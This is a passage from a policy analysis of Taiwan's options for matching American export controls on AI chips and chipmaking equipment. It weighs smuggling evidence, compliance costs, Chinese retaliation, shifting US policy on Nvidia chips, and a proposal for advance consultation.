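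There is reasonable evidence that the trade through Taiwan is significant. The 74 servers in the Keelung case would hold 592 chips if each had the usual eight, which is a useful cluster but a small part of what a large AI company needs. The Super Micro case in the United States is much bigger. At US$400,000 a server, the alleged US$2.5 billion in transactions would pay for more than 6,000 servers. But both cases are still allegations, and nobody knows how much of this trade would move elsewhere if Taiwan stopped it. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad.

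The claim about Taiwanese law is the strongest of the five. Only Taiwanese officers can seize a crate in Keelung.

Whether American rules are the best model depends on the type of rule. A shared formula for chip performance saves everyone work, so Taiwan has little reason to invent another. But the DSET researcher whom Focus Taiwan interviewed advised reviewing the names on American lists before adopting them. Licensing policy depends on how much risk a government will accept.

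### Lost sales

A Taiwanese control on AI servers would block fewer legal sales than one might expect, since the most powerful servers already need an American licence to go to China. Taiwan would lose more legal business only if it refused a sale that Washington had approved, or set its threshold below the American one. Honest companies would still have to fill in more forms. *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Taiwanese press reports that the ban "is bound to increase corporate compliance costs". That is surely true, although the companies already do much of the work for BIS.

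The Dutch have more to lose because China accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024, and each addition to the control list can reduce orders for the country's most valuable company. The Dutch government has therefore adopted controls in stages and insists that it decides on national security grounds. It now also answers to parliament for decisions on ASML's older machines.

South Korea is in an awkward position because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their memory chips in China and need American tools to keep those factories running. In August 2025 the United States announced that it would end the companies' standing permission to bring in such tools. It later replaced that permission with annual approvals. Officials in Seoul could reasonably conclude that they need to cooperate more closely with Washington, or that their cooperation so far has given them little certainty.

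### Chinese retaliation

After Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025, China blacklisted eight Taiwanese defence contractors, which probably sold little to China. The Straits Times quoted a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accusing Taiwan's ruling party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". China can do more, as it did in 2024 when it ended tariff preferences on 134 Taiwanese products soon after President Lai Ching-te took office. But it has been careful with electronics because Chinese factories need Taiwanese chips.

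At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, saying the company's management was putting European supplies at risk. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers on several continents began to run short of parts. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Because they had acted under a law on the supply of goods and not under export controls, the case is better evidence of how much damage China can do than of which export rules would provoke it.

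China has also punished cooperation with the United States. In October 2025 it sanctioned five American subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean, a South Korean shipbuilder, for helping an American investigation into Chinese shipbuilding. The same month it announced licence requirements for many foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chipmaking. It suspended both measures in November as part of its truce with Washington. The rare earth rule would have hurt chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea regardless of their governments' export controls, so staying out of America's policy does not fully protect a country.

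South Korea has nevertheless had a sensible reason to wait. CSIS suggests that Seoul might be content to remain under the FDPR, because China would then have less reason to blame it. Korean toolmakers would still lose restricted sales, but Washington would be refusing them. However, South Korea would have no say in the refusals. Its July 2026 proposal to widen its own entries for AI chips and chipmaking machines suggests that it now accepts more of the risk of Chinese blame.

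Taiwan's government seems to have accepted it too. TechNews reported in June 2026 that possible Chinese economic coercion was no longer a factor in Taiwan's plans to tighten chip controls. This reflects the government's priorities, but the plans could still prove expensive. A control covering every Chinese customer would be much broader than the Huawei listing, so China's response to the listing may be a poor guide to how it would respond to the new control.

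### When Washington changes its mind

Taiwan could bear these costs to support an American policy that Washington then abandons. When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, the company took a charge of US$4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. By August Washington was approving sales again in exchange for a share of the proceeds. In December President Trump announced he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200, and BIS changed its licensing policy the next month.

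Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended this in July 2025, saying that selling China chips that were not America's best would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Washington has also tightened some restrictions. TechNews notes that the Defense Department updated its list of Chinese military companies in 2026 to cover 80 parent companies and 188 entities in all, and in November BIS restricted remote access to chips. Still, a partner has trouble planning when Washington treats the H20 as a danger in April and as a source of revenue in August.

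Taiwan's exposure to these changes would depend on how it copied the American threshold. If its regulation referred to the American rule "as amended", BIS would in effect change Taiwanese law each time it amended the rule. If Taiwan wrote the number into its own list, the control would stay the same until Taiwanese officials changed it. Article 5.2 does not forbid Taiwan from being stricter than the United States, since the duty not to undermine American controls applies only to weaker rules.

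Taiwan would find it hard to set stricter controls than the United States. Under the January 2026 rule, H200s for China must pass through an independent laboratory in the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so to block them Taiwan would have to refuse an export to the United States, its most important security partner, because the chips would then go to China. A Taiwanese minister seems unlikely to do this for long.

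Taiwan could not be more lenient than the United States, because the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR) would still apply. This weakens the objection that aligning with US controls would take away Taiwan's freedom to decide, at least for advanced chips, where American law had already removed most of that freedom. By writing its own control, Taiwan would gain the right to investigate and to refuse direct shipments.

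The objection is stronger for goods that American law does not reach, where Taiwan has the most discretion to lose. Taiwan can now decide whether a local company may sell lenses or ordinary machine parts to a buyer on the American list. The ART's paragraph on listed buyers pushes it to restrict many of those sales, even though some buyers may be listed because of an American trade dispute or negotiation that has nothing to do with Taiwan.

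### Selective adoption and consultation

One reply to these objections is to adopt American controls selectively. Taiwan could copy the technical formula, review the names one by one and write its own licensing policy, giving its own reasons for each decision. It seems to be heading that way. One of Bloomberg's sources said in June that Taiwan had agreed to follow the American approach "directionally", and that senior officials on both sides still had to approve the details.

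Selective adoption leaves some gaps for smugglers, and American officials may see it as avoiding the difficult parts. It also makes equivalence harder to claim, because the December 2024 test requires the same licence review policy as well as the same list. Japan's exemption suggests Washington will tolerate some differences in a partner it trusts. Taiwan could reasonably ask for similar treatment of its chipmaking equipment. An exemption for such equipment already exists, and it would save Taiwanese exporters from needing a licence.

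Taiwan could also ask for consultation before the United States changes its rules. The ART obliges Taiwan to consult on listed buyers, and the United States "intends to notify" Taiwan of certain import restrictions, but it has made no similar promise about its export controls. A useful arrangement would give Taiwanese officials the draft text in confidence a few weeks early, whether BIS planned to tighten or loosen a control. They could then publish a matching rule on the same day, or explain beforehand why they would not. South Korean packaging companies would have welcomed a few weeks' notice of the American change of November 2026, for which they had about two days to prepare.

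Washington has some reason to agree to consult Taipei first, since controls that start on the same day leave buyers less time to stockpile. It may worry about leaks, and a president who wanted a quick deal with Beijing could ignore the promise. Even so, an American official who had to call first would hear Taipei's objections before the decision was public.

The ART lets either side request "reasonable modifications", so Taiwan could propose such a clause. It probably has the most bargaining power before its legislature votes, while Washington still wants the agreement approved. But the 25 per cent tariff remains possible until the American investigation ends, so Taiwanese negotiators may prefer to secure the lower rate before asking for anything else.
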